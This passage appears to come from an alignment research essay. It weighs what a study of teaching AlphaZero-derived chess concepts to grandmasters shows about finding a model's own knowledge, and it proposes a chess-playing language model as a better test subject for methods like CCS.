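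This answers one version of the sceptic's doubt, by showing that a network can contain useful concepts that human experts lack and that researchers can find some of them by looking inside it. Because only four players took part, it is weaker evidence of how much such teaching helps.

The study is less informative about how to tell a model's own beliefs from its representation of human beliefs. AlphaZero learned from self-play and had no need to represent what grandmasters think, so there was no feature for human opinion to confuse with its knowledge. It also doesn't read true-or-false statements, which CCS requires. A language model that had learned chess from both self-play and books would be a better subject. Researchers could choose positions that the books misjudge, see which candidate feature agrees with the books, and play the positions out to establish the right answer.

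Teaching people also favours concepts that people can learn. Once the grandmasters had learned a concept, they could apply it and judge the results, so it was no longer beyond human competence. An unfamiliar concept that no grandmaster could learn, like the fact about transistors in the attack on the vault, would have produced no improvement. The researchers couldn't have told it apart from a wrong concept.
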